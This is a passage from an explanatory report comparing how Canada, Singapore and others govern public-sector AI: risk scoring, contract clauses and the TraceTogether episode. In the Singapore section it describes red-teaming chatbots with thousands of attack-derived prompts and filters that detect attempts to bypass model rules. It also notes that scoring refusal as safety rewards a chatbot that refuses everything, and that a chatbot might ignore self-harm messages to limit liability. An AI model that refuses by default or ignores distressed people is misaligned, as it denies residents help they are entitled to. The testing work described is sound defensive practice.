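| Impact: effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 | 28 |
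| Data: personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| Risk score | 65 | 169 | 95 |
| Consultations: whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other safeguards: data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 | 58 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 62 |

The department deducts 15% from the risk score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, and otherwise leaves the risk score unchanged. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the deduction requires at least 62 points. The department then divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

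The ranking software scores 95 out of 169 for risk, or 56%, which puts it in level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 14.25 from the risk score, leaving 80.75, or 48%, which is level II. With 61 points there is no deduction, and the software stays in level III.

For most systems the deduction makes no difference to the level, because the risk score is too far above the next boundary:

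| Level from the risk score alone | Risk scores | Scores that fall one level with 62 mitigation points or more |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 42 | None |
| II | 43 to 84 | 43 to 49 |
| III | 85 to 126 | 85 to 99 |
| IV | 127 to 169 | 127 to 149 |

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and a system that scores 150 or more stays in level IV however good its safeguards are. Because the deduction is a percentage, it takes more points off higher scores. It can lower 23 of the 43 possible scores in level IV, where the directive requires the most of departments, but only 7 of the 42 in level II.

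The Secretariat publishes the bands in whole percentages (0 to 25, 26 to 50 and so on) without a rule for the fractions between them. A risk score of 85 is 50.3%, which the table above treats as level III because it is more than 50%. If the online form rounds percentages to the nearest whole number, 85 belongs in level II, 43 in level I and 127 in level III. Each range in the last column would then move up by one point, becoming 44 to 50, 86 to 100 and 128 to 150. The ranking software's result is the same either way, but a system that scored 100 with strong safeguards would come out at exactly 85 after the deduction, so its level would depend on the rounding rule.

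The weights also affect a system's level, and data carries slightly more points than impact. A system with the gravest possible effects would score 52 for impact. Adding the full 8 points for the type of decision would bring it to only 60, or 36%, which is level II. It would need another 25 points from the remaining areas to reach level III. Most systems with serious effects would easily score those points because they tend to use sensitive personal data. The exception would be a simple, easily explained formula that cut off people's income using two or three unclassified facts about them.

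### What each level requires

The table follows the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which officials circulated before they adopted the present text in 2025. The present text has different clause numbers, and some wording may have changed. The current peer review guide gives the same numbers of reviewers as the draft, and Mabkhout, who cites the 2025 text, confirms that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

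| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every channel where people use the service | Same as level I | The notice must also direct people to a published explanation of the system | Same as level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation on the department's website | Also a personal explanation with any refusal of a benefit or service | Same as level II | Same as level II |
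| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, who write independent reports |
| Human review | The system may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | Same as level I | An official must make the final decision | Same as level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

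The requirements for levels I and II used to be lighter. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice at level I and no formal approval to operate at either level.

At level II the software can decide by itself, but at level III it cannot. Applicants would otherwise notice little difference in the paperwork, since both levels require the same number of reviewers and the same personal explanation. A department at level III must also give staff recurring technical training on the system and have its most senior official sign off.

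Suppose the welfare department wants its software not only to rank applications but also to refuse the 500 flagged ones automatically. This change would require a new assessment. Suppose the risk score is again 95. With 61 mitigation points, an official must decide each case, which takes 250 hours at half an hour a case. With 62 points, the department can avoid that work and let the software refuse all 500 applications without an official reading the refusals. The 400 applicants whose papers were in order would each get an explanation and could challenge the refusal, but only after losing the payment.

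The human decision at level III may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Mabkhout notes that the directive does not address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because it seems neutral and scientific. The 2024 draft would require officials to review each recommendation for accuracy and appropriateness, so they could not simply click "hold payment" when they saw a score. It would also require departments to record each human override. If officials at the benefit office overrode 2 of 500 recommendations when 400 were wrong, the record would show that their review was a formality.

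### Departments that score themselves

Mabkhout points out that departments assess their own systems. The project team answers the questions, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that would use the system approves the answers. The department must have evidence ready in case someone asks for it. New Zealand's risk matrix has the same weakness.

Canada has a check that New Zealand lacks. A peer reviewer must first compare the department's answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If the answers don't match the evidence, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work, and must declare conflicts of interest. However, the department chooses the reviewer, and the guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict.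 The reviewer does not have to reproduce the system's results.

Peer review also starts only at level II. A system with a risk score of 49 and 62 mitigation points gets a final score of 41.65, or 25%, which is level I, so no outside expert would check whether it deserved those points. A department that overstates its safeguards or understates its risks enough to reach level I therefore also avoids the reviewer most likely to notice.

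The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer the less its owner knows about it. If the supplier of the ranking software will not disclose how it collected its training data, for example, the department might score 23 points for data instead of 34. The risk score would then fall from 95 to 84, just under 50% of the maximum, and the software would be in level II without a single safeguard. Agencies that buy finished software will often be in this position.

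The instruction may have a practical reason. A team completes the first questionnaire at the start of design, when it cannot know many of the answers, and scoring each unknown as the worst case would push nearly every new project into the upper levels. That would not justify applying the same instruction to the second questionnaire, which the team completes just before launch. By then, not knowing where the data came from is a risk in itself, and scoring unknowns as high risk would give the department a reason to press the supplier for an answer. A peer reviewer could object to a blank, but can check the department's answers only against the evidence that exists.

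The 80% threshold gives departments no incentive to raise their mitigation score from 62 points to 77, and a department with 61 has the same level as one with none. The "other safeguards" area alone carries 67 points, so a department could score nothing for consultation and still earn the deduction. For the ranking software, the 62nd point lowers the risk score by 14.25 points and the other mitigation points have no effect. If the deduction instead rose in proportion to the mitigation score, up to the same 15%, each point would lower the risk score by about 0.2. The levels would still have boundaries, but a single answer would rarely move a system across one.

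*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), which looks for a model for the assessments that the EU's AI statute requires, objects that the same rule's 80% and 15% figures are "set without any evidence for their value" and that some of the scores appear contradictory. The Secretariat's description of the rule does not explain how it chose the figures. A government can reasonably choose a round number when it has no data, and a department must have most of the safeguards in place to reach 80%. But the Secretariat has had years of completed assessments, and could use them to check whether systems just below the threshold differ from those just above it.

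*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes an earlier version of the questionnaire on different grounds. It examined a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found yes-or-no questions that seemed subjective, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", with no room to elaborate. The mitigation questions covered whether a documented process existed for handling unexpected impacts, but not the design details that might cause them. A department can therefore earn points for having a document regardless of its content. The current form has some room for text, and the officials who led the latest revision proposed more questions that call for a description, including one on the model.

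The questionnaire has advantages over a written report, which help explain why the designers chose it. Mabkhout, citing a 2018 article by Karlin, contrasts it with earlier text-based approaches. The Secretariat developed it in the open after consulting public institutions, academics and civil society groups, and released it under an open licence for others to reuse. Any official or journalist can read the questions and work out how a department reached its level. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level; New Zealand's wording, "isolated and/or not serious", could not guarantee that. A team can see early in the design how another safeguard would change its level. But a team with 61 points can also see exactly how many more it needs, so its final version may reflect a better system or a more generous reading of one question.

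### Four reviews and the 2026 deadline

At first the government had to review the directive every six months. According to Mabkhout, this kept the responsible team constantly revising it, with too little time to consult properly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of consultation slides, summarises the earlier rounds. The first review, in 2020–21, strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance. The second, in 2021–22, produced guidelines for interpreting the requirements.

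The third review led to larger changes. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found problems with scope, the governance of models, explanations and the timing of publication, among other things. The amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The directive, which had covered only services to people outside government, now also covered internal decisions such as hiring, performance management and security screening. Departments had to publish the assessment and the peer review before launch, and to test the model for bias as well as the data. The questionnaire gained questions on why a department wanted to automate and how the system might affect people with disabilities. The government would review the directive every two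 years. New systems had until October 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 2024.

The fourth review began in the summer of 2024, and the Secretariat sought comments until 8 January 2025, according to its page on the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The slides set out proposals on seven topics. Several would strengthen the safeguards for applicants:

- Departments would test systems for accuracy and for possible infringements of human rights, as well as for bias.
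- They would record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use the records to correct problems.
- Recourse would have to be timely, effective and easy to use.
- The directive would also cover the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament, whom the 2023 text excluded.

The Secretariat also proposed listing unacceptable uses in a separate directive on digital services. Its examples included inferring people's emotions to make decisions about them without human oversight, and taking police action against someone solely because of a predicted probability of crime. Other proposals concerned compliance, such as giving the Secretariat a summary before each launch.

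One proposal, however, loosened the directive. The 2023 text required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, with some exceptions. The Secretariat wanted to drop this requirement because no other federal source code had to be released. Dropping it made the rules consistent but removed a way to check a system without relying on the department's own answers.

The draft also rewrote the definitions of the four levels. The 2023 definitions described only the likely effects of a decision and how long they would last. The draft added the context in which a system operates and the sensitivity of its data. The new definitions better describe what the questionnaire had always scored, since more than half of the risk points come from areas other than impact and decision type.

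The government published the revised directive in June 2025, according to an official presentation on the website of the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO). By Mabkhout's account, much of the draft survived in the 2025 text, including the tests for infringements of rights and the approval of each assessment by a named official. The directive no longer defines AI itself, and the definition is now in another Treasury Board policy. Mabkhout regrets this, though it matters less than it might because the directive applies to automated systems whether or not they use AI.

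Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the revised text. The date comes from two secondary sources, *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada, and Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a supplier's guide. It is probably right, because the Secretariat dated its revised scope guide 24 June 2025 and had also given existing systems a year to comply in 2023. "Existing" presumably means systems that departments developed or bought between April 2020 and June 2025, since the scope guide still exempts older systems that departments have not significantly modified. A benefit-ranking tool from 2021 therefore had to meet the new requirements by the summer of 2026, while an unmodified one from 2019 did not need an assessment.

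## Singapore's internal rules and shared testing tools

While Canada publishes its questionnaire and leaves each department to fill it in, Singapore's central administration keeps many of its rules internal and builds the checks into software that its agencies share. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) does most of this work, and its engineers run platforms on which other agencies build and host their systems. A team that uses those platforms complies with some of the rules by default.

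### Instruction Manual 8 and the 2018 act

Instruction Manual 8 (IM8) is the government's internal policy on information technology, which GovTech administers and public agencies must follow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for autonomous systems, notes that the government has not published the manual in full. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials' speeches and articles.

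A revision in 2024 matched the manual's controls to the risk of each system. In a speech in April 2026, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, contrasted the new manual with a "one-size-fits-all approach" (Thian, *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*). Officials wanted to cut the burden on lower-risk applications, "which are the majority", according to *AI in the Public Service* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS. Critical services keep stricter controls. For systems in between, agency leaders must use their own judgment, on the reasoning that nobody else can own the risk.

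GovTech also launched a compliance portal in 2024. An agency picks the controls for its system, and the portal translates them into code that other GovTech platforms can read. Those platforms then compare the controls with the system's software and cloud settings, as often as daily. If a control requires encryption, for example, a scan could find an unencrypted database the next morning, while a yearly audit might take months to find it. This works for rules that a computer can check, but not for questions such as whether a benefit office treats single parents fairly.

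IM8 is an internal instruction, but the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 backs up the government's control over data with legislation. The act lets ministers give binding directions to statutory boards, the legally separate agencies that run services such as public housing. A direction can require a board to share data with other agencies, for purposes such as better policy or more efficient services. The act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose government data without authority, use it for personal gain or re-identify people in anonymised records. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$5,000, two years in prison, or both.

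These offences would apply to a clerk who sold a neighbour's income records, but not to a benefit office that was authorised to feed the same records into its ranking software and got bad scores. The applicants could not turn to the privacy regulator either, because its act exempts public agencies.

### A chatbot for residents

Suppose the benefit office wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. Its officials might start with the *Public Sector AI Playbook*, a guide from the Smart Nation Digital Government Group for public officers without technical training. They would define the problem, measure how many hours staff spend on inquiries and set a target for reducing those hours. They would also consider whether AI suits the job. The guide recommends AI for repetitive decisions that officials have data on but cannot easily reduce to rules.

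The officials would then look at the government's own AI products before any commercial one. The playbook lists eight, including a chatbot platform. The Municipal Services Office used it for a WhatsApp and Telegram service that takes residents' reports of neighbourhood problems and passes them to the right agency. The playbook is mainly a guide to starting projects. It covers three of the five recommendations in the government's AI strategy and omits the one on governance, and its link to the full strategy leads to an internal government network.

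The playbook describes AI that can do only specific tasks, so a team that wants to use a large language model needs newer resources. GovTech's PlatformAI offers commercial models that it has already approved, with safety filters.

**Setting the risk level.** The team must decide how risky the system is under IM8. A chatbot that repeats what is already on the office's website would probably count as low risk. One that looks up a resident's application handles personal data and would probably need tighter control over who can see the records. Without published criteria like Canada's, an outsider can only guess at the rating. ETHOS mentions data protection, cybersecurity and a backup in case the service fails as basic measures. These would protect a resident's file but would not show whether the chatbot's answers were right.

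GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook* gives developers guidance on the model itself, explaining how to test an application and choose filters. It refers them to the digital ministry's circulars for governance, and to a chat channel, open only to public officers, for updates.

GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) describes two tools that GovTech provides under the name AI Guardian. Litmus tests an application with hostile prompts before launch, and Sentinel filters messages once the application is running. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that led GovTech to develop Litmus. In that trial, the researchers tested two chatbots that agencies were about to open to the public.

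The team first sorted harms into three groups: undesirable content, such as hate speech or sexual material; specialised advice on law, money or health; and political content that might make the civil service look partisan. It then assembled 1,600 basic prompts, some in Singlish, the local English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. It used known attack techniques to create 21 harder versions of each, adding another 33,600 prompts. The test treats the chatbot as a black box. It sends in a prompt, and a second language model judges whether the chatbot refused.

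The score is the share of prompts that get a safe reply. If the benefit chatbot replied safely to 1,520 of the 1,600 basic prompts, it would score 95%. Goh and colleagues use refusal as a practical stand-in for safety, so a chatbot that refused every question would score 100%. They warn that the score does not measure usefulness, which a team must test separately.

A chatbot's refusal to answer can also protect the agency more than the resident. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner, fearing liability, might want it to ignore a message about self-harm even if its reply would be safe and sympathetic. Someone about to lose their home could easily send a benefit office such a message.

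The benefit office would have to leave out some of the tests, because its chatbot exists to discuss money and entitlements. GovTech allows this, and gives the example of a biology chatbot that need not refuse medical questions. But the taxonomy omits the most likely serious error, telling an eligible family that it does not qualify. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary national guide from January 2026, does include tests for inaccurate answers and bias. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media and telecoms regulator, prepared it with GovTech's help.

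A bad test result does not block the launch. Goh and colleagues set no pass mark, because tolerable risk varies between uses, and suggest that teams treat their first score as a baseline. They add that an application with a poor score can still be safe to launch, since a login requirement, for instance, might deter abuse. This is reasonable for a low-stakes service. It also leaves the decision with the agency that wants the chatbot, as New Zealand's risk matrix does.

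Once the chatbot is running, Sentinel can check each message on its way to the language model and each reply on its way back. Its filters look for abusive content, attempts to bypass the model's rules, and questions unrelated to the service. Each filter returns a score between 0 and 1, and the team decides what the application should do with it. In GovTech's example, the application logs a message that scores up to 0.33, warns the user up to 0.66 and blocks anything higher. Running several filters at once can catch a message that some of them would miss. In a sample result that GovTech published, a message scored 0 for every kind of harmful content and 0.29 for being off topic, but 0.98 as an attempt to bypass the rules, so the application would block it under the example thresholds.

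Stricter filter thresholds catch more abusive messages but also block more harmless ones. Suppose residents send 10,000 messages, 100 of them abusive. A filter that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would also block 99 harmless messages, just over half of all the messages it blocked. GovTech suggests giving priority to detecting harm in healthcare and to avoiding false alarms in customer service, and a benefit office has some of both concerns.

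The quality of the filter also depends on the resident's language. GovTech built its own content filter, LionGuard, because foreign products handled Singlish badly. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) reports F1 scores for the second version. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on one Singlish test, against 64.0 for OpenAI's filter. On the same test in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, it scored 66.6, while filters from Google and Meta reached about 73. The training data had almost no Tamil, and adding machine-translated examples made the results worse. A resident who writes to the benefit office in Tamil would therefore get less reliable filtering than one who writes in Singlish.

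The three sets of tools check different things:

| Tool | What it measures | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| IM8 portal and scanning platforms | Whether software and cloud settings match the chosen controls | The system's owner sees the gap and has to close it |
| Litmus | The share of hostile prompts that get a safe reply | The team decides whether to fix the problem, add filters or launch anyway |
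| Sentinel | How likely each message is to be harmful, off topic or an attack | The application logs, warns or blocks, at thresholds the team can adjust |

Litmus and Sentinel are for generative AI, so the office would not use them for its other software, which ranks applications for checking. The ranking team could follow the fairness advice in GovTech's playbook. According to the Smart Nation Digital Government Group, other agencies already use similar tools. The manpower ministry ranks companies by their likelihood of breaking safety rules, and SkillsFuture Singapore, which funds adult training, uses models to look for suspicious grant claims. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduced a separate framework for AI agents.

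### Take-up, scores and audits

GovTech publishes a lot about its tools but little about the results agencies get with them. Anyone can download LionGuard 2 and read its scores, including the poor ones. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* ranks commercial language models on local safety tests. On one test, the top third of models refused or safely redirected at least 88% of hostile prompts, so even one of these models might comply with up to one in eight. The benchmark's scores are for the models alone, before an agency adds its instructions, documents and filters.

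The scores of the applications that residents use are not public. Goh and colleagues report that the trial found risks early enough for the developers to deal with them and made the agencies more confident, but they do not give either chatbot's score before or after the fixes. The agencies' confidence is weak evidence that the chatbots are safe, because the agencies were about to launch them.

Take-up is just as hard to judge, because GovTech's public descriptions of AI Guardian do not give the number of the government's more than 2,000 digital systems that have gone through Litmus or run behind Sentinel. In November 2026 GovTech's product page, *Litmus* (2025), still labelled the tool a proof of concept, though nobody had updated the page since May 2025. Sentinel is better established. It began as a trial service that GovTech advised against using in live systems, but by April 2026 it was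 part of PlatformAI, according to Thian, so agencies that get their models there also get the filters.

One independent body does look inside agencies and publish what it finds. The Auditor-General checks public accounts under the constitution and the Audit Act 1966, and reports to the president and parliament. A parliamentary committee can then call agencies to account. In the Auditor-General's Office's *Report of the Auditor-General* (2026), auditors described weak IT controls at three organisations:

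- SkillsFuture Singapore did not promptly disable old operating-system accounts on its training grants system, and reviewed too little of what its database administrators did. Its IT supplier's staff could get into both the test version and the live one.
- Workforce Singapore, which shares the grants system, was also slow to disable the accounts of users who no longer needed them.
- GIC, the state investment company, allowed unlimited login attempts on the most powerful account of a system that exchanges investment instructions. It also applied security patches late.

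Automated daily checks ought to catch slow removal of old accounts, though the auditors do not say whether the grants system used the IM8 portal. An audit seven years earlier had also found weak IT oversight in several government bodies (Thet, 2019, *S’pore Auditor-General finds lapses in contract management & IT oversight*). In September 2025, after a member of parliament asked about recurring lapses, the Ministry of Finance promised stricter checks on access rights and more automation, with internal auditors tracking the fixes (*Strengthening Financial Governance, Procurement Practices and IT Controls across Government*, 2025). The 2026 findings may partly concern months before that promise. The Ministry of Finance (2026) accepted the findings on the government's behalf.

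The 2026 audit also found that the Housing and Development Board had not consulted the immigration authority's records when checking where applicants lived. It relied on its own records and the applicants' declarations, and as a result gave flats and grants to people who did not qualify. The 2018 act lets the government require agencies to share data, but someone still has to request the data.

The auditors check samples and say that this does not reveal every weakness. They focus mainly on public money. If they found no problems with access rights and patches, a refused applicant would still not know whether software had ranked the case fairly. None of the 29 main observations in the 2026 report is about the accuracy or bias of an AI system.

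On fairness to individuals, residents mostly have to rely on the government's own statements. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) states that officials oversee all AI-assisted decisions affecting citizens, and that citizens can understand how such decisions are made. Taken literally, this goes further than Canada's directive, which lets lower-level systems make decisions on their own, but it appears only in an explanatory article on GovTech's website.

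### TraceTogether

Singapore has already had one public test of such a promise. In March 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record nearby users so that health officials could trace people exposed to COVID-19. It later handed out tokens that did the same job. Through ministers and the app's privacy statement, the government assured users that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By January 2021 about 4.2 million people, or 78% of residents, had joined, and the government planned to require TraceTogether for entry to many public places.

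On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use data from TraceTogether, the government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code lets police demand any data they need for an investigation. The government amended the app's privacy statement the same day. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, told parliament that he had not thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By then the police had sought the data in one case, a murder investigation.

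The Public Sector (Governance) Act did not help, because it punishes officials who act without authority, and the police had authority. The promise was only a statement of policy, so the police's statutory power prevailed over it. By Balakrishnan's account, the minister in charge had simply overlooked a general law that applied to his own project.

After a public outcry, the government announced on 8 January that it would legislate, and parliament passed an amendment to the COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act on 2 February. The amendment overrode other laws, including the Criminal Procedure Code, and limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. An official who used the data for anything else faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Agencies also had to delete the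 data once they no longer needed it for contact tracing.

The law gave users protection they could rely on, but it was weaker than the original promise because police could still use the data in serious cases. A question in parliament led to the law, which passed within a month of the disclosure, helped by the governing party's large majority. By the time the question was asked, people had been handing over data for nine months, relying on an assurance that was wrong.

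The benefit chatbot would raise the same issue, because residents might tell it about their income, their health or who lives with them. Even if the office promised to use those conversations only to answer questions, the police could still demand them under the Criminal Procedure Code, unless parliament passed a specific limit as it did for contact tracing.

### The case for and against central control

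Central control lets every agency draw on the same scarce engineers. Few benefit offices could build a filter that recognises Singlish insults, but GovTech built one with about 26,000 training examples and can retrain it in under two minutes. When attackers find a new way to trick chatbots, GovTech can improve one shared filter for all the connected applications, so each agency doesn't have to write its own defence. Singapore's agencies get working software, whereas New Zealand's received a charter and a questionnaire. ETHOS also argues that officials who do not feel competent to assess a risk tend to avoid it, so central help may make AI use more common as well as safer.

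Uniform tools also spread their own faults. If LionGuard is weak in Tamil, so is every service that depends on it alone, whereas a misjudged risk rating in New Zealand affects only one agency. Singapore's arrangement also depends on a foreign supplier, because LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI model to turn text into numbers. If OpenAI changed that model, GovTech would have to retrain and retest LionGuard 2.

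The more serious objection is that the same administration writes the rules, builds the tests, runs the services and decides whether a score is good enough. Canada's departments also assess themselves, but they must publish the result, and an outside expert checks it at level II and above. Singapore's Auditor-General independently checks IT controls, but nobody outside the government routinely checks how the AI affects residents. TraceTogether suggests that good engineering and well-meaning ministers are no substitute for such checks. Its engineers built the app to collect little data, but what the government told people was wrong.

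GovTech has a fair reason to keep some results private, because a list of prompts that defeat a government chatbot would help attackers. But it could still publish overall scores, the number of systems tested and how many launched despite a poor result. It has already published LionGuard's weakness in Tamil, which would help an attacker more than an average score would.

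## What governments can require in AI contracts

GovTech can retrain its own filter, but it cannot stop OpenAI from changing the underlying model unless OpenAI has agreed not to. New Zealand's charter and Canada's directive have the same gap because they are addressed to agencies and impose no obligations on suppliers. A contract binds the supplier, but ordinarily only the parties can enforce it, so an applicant cannot sue over a broken audit clause.

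Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. New Zealand's Contract and Commercial Law Act 2017 and Singapore's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 2001 let an outsider enforce a promise if the parties intended that, and Canadian courts recognise narrower exceptions. A government could therefore give every applicant a contractual right to an explanation from the supplier. But few suppliers would accept thousands of possible claimants without raising the price, and commercial contracts in Singapore routinely exclude the 2001 act, so in practice applicants depend on the agency to enforce its own rights under the contract.

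### Published clauses and their legal status

The most detailed published wording for AI contracts is European. It grew out of clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published EU-wide versions in September 2023 and updated them on 5 March 2025. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is the full version for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. There is also a light version for other systems and a commentary, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The clauses are voluntary, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes, and the Commission does not treat them as its official position. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses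 for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update minor and said the commentary barely explains how to use the clauses.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology, published version 2.0 of its AI clauses on 17 March 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*). Its *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* builds similar clauses into a complete contract. Agencies do not have to use the clauses, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expected other customers to copy at least some of them.

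Chile went furthest by making standard tender terms for AI projects compulsory, though its procurement agency, ChileCompra, later withdrew them. The table shows the status of each set of terms and the Canadian directive's rule on access to suppliers' software.

| Wording | Version | Do buyers have to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU clauses for high-risk AI | February 2025, published in March | No |
| Australian AI clauses | Version 2.0, March 2025; cloud contract template, version 1 | No |
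| Chilean standard tender terms | Resolution 60 of 2022 | Yes, for about a year; ChileCompra revoked them in December 2023 |
| Canadian access rule | 2023 text of the directive, which the Treasury Board revised in June 2025 | Yes, for systems used in administrative decisions |

New Zealand's Government Procurement Rules cover how agencies advertise and award contracts, and its AI guidance for public servants gives advice on buying, so each agency's lawyers have to settle the AI clauses themselves. Singapore does not routinely publish its technology contracts, which makes their AI terms hard to judge from outside.

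A New Zealand agency could copy the European contract clauses now. Most of them repeat duties that the AI Act places on suppliers and that regulators enforce in the EU, but in New Zealand only the agency would enforce them. The clauses would still help the agency, because suppliers that sell high-risk systems in Europe have to prepare much of the same paperwork anyway.

### Testing, access and audit

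The European Commission clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. An annex on accuracy only instructs the buyer to describe the required levels, so the buyer has to supply the figures. If the buyer leaves the annex blank, the contract requires only "appropriate" accuracy.

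Choosing the pass mark and the size of the test takes some statistics. Suppose the benefit office wants at least 100 of the 500 applications that its software flags to contain an error, a hit rate of 20%. Software with a true hit rate of exactly 20% would, by chance, find fewer than 100 errors in almost half of all such tests, and its supplier could fairly dispute a failure. If the office lowers the pass mark to 85, the same software would fail only about one test in 25, but software with a true hit rate of 17% would pass about half the time. Testing on 2,000 past applications instead of 500 would halve the chance variation in the measured hit rate. An office without a statistician may not notice these problems until a supplier disputes a result.

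Under the European clauses, the supplier itself checks that the system conforms to the contract, and the remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". The audit clause is therefore especially important. It lets the buyer inspect once per calendar year and after any substantial modification, interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. If the buyer finds a breach, it sets a deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions, which is one of the few ways a contract can help people who did not sign it.

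Cost is the most likely reason a buyer would never use its audit clause. The buyer always pays its own auditor, and it also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the contract. Suppose the ranking software costs $150,000 a year, the auditor charges $60,000 and the supplier's time comes to $20,000. An audit that found no breach would cost the buyer $80,000, more than half the annual price, and one that found a breach would still cost $60,000. In Australia's template, the clause for auditing the seller's AI records is optional.

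Canada's rule is compulsory but narrower. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a department that uses proprietary software must hold every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to access and test the system where, in the words of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, this is "necessary for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". According to the law firm Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the supplier must also accept outside auditors. Under this wording, a department needs a specific reason to examine the system, so wanting to check whether it treats single parents fairly might not be enough unless someone opens an audit first.

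The duty to hold every version suits software that a department installs on its own computers. A company that runs a large language model as a cloud service does not give customers copies, so a department would have to find another product, use a model whose weights anyone can download, or accept less than the directive requires. A department that buys a tool to translate its internal memos does not have to secure any access, because the directive does not cover that tool.

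### Documentation and explanation

The European clauses make technical documentation part of delivery. The documentation must describe the main design choices, the origin of the training data, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and it must include signed and dated test reports. It must also let the buyer or a third party check compliance. With this documentation, the benefit office could answer the questions about training data that it would otherwise leave blank on Canada's questionnaire.

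A supplier can only hand over what it has, and a note in the European clauses says the article on data presupposes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets. A local firm that built a benefits tool on a model from OpenAI or Google could not promise that the training data was representative. If it signed anyway, the office would have a claim against a small company over data the company never controlled.

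The European model treats the explanation of individual decisions as a separate, optional clause. A buyer who keeps the clause can ask the supplier for whatever technical information it needs to explain how the system produced a particular output, and can pass this on to the person affected. A further option extends the supplier's duty to source code and data sets. In Canada, a department needs a similar clause for any system at level II or above, because the directive requires it to give a personal explanation with each refusal of a benefit, whether or not its supplier cooperates.

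Australia's version, also optional, covers "the logic behind an individual AI Output" and the features that contributed to it, "in accordance with best industry practice". This is a meaningful obligation for a scoring formula, since the supplier can list the factors and their weights. For a large language model it requires much less, because no developer can yet fully explain why a model produced a given sentence. The supplier could follow the industry's best practice and still not give the applicant a useful explanation.

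### Government data, model changes and incidents

Limits on how suppliers use and share data are among the easier terms to obtain. The European clauses bar the supplier from using the buyer's data "for any purpose other than the performance of the Agreement", apart from exceptions that the parties list in an annex. The Australian template requires the seller to keep officials' prompts and the system's answers confidential, and not to merge them into an AI system unless the contract provides for it. Click-through terms are a common way around negotiated ones, so the template also provides that if an official has to click "I agree" before using the product, the terms behind the button "will not be enforceable".

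Breaches of these limits are hard to detect because an agency cannot see whether its records have been used to train a model overseas. The European buyer can demand proof that the supplier destroyed the data, but deleting the files does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The clause is a stronger deterrent to a company with a reputation to lose than to a small firm close to bankruptcy.

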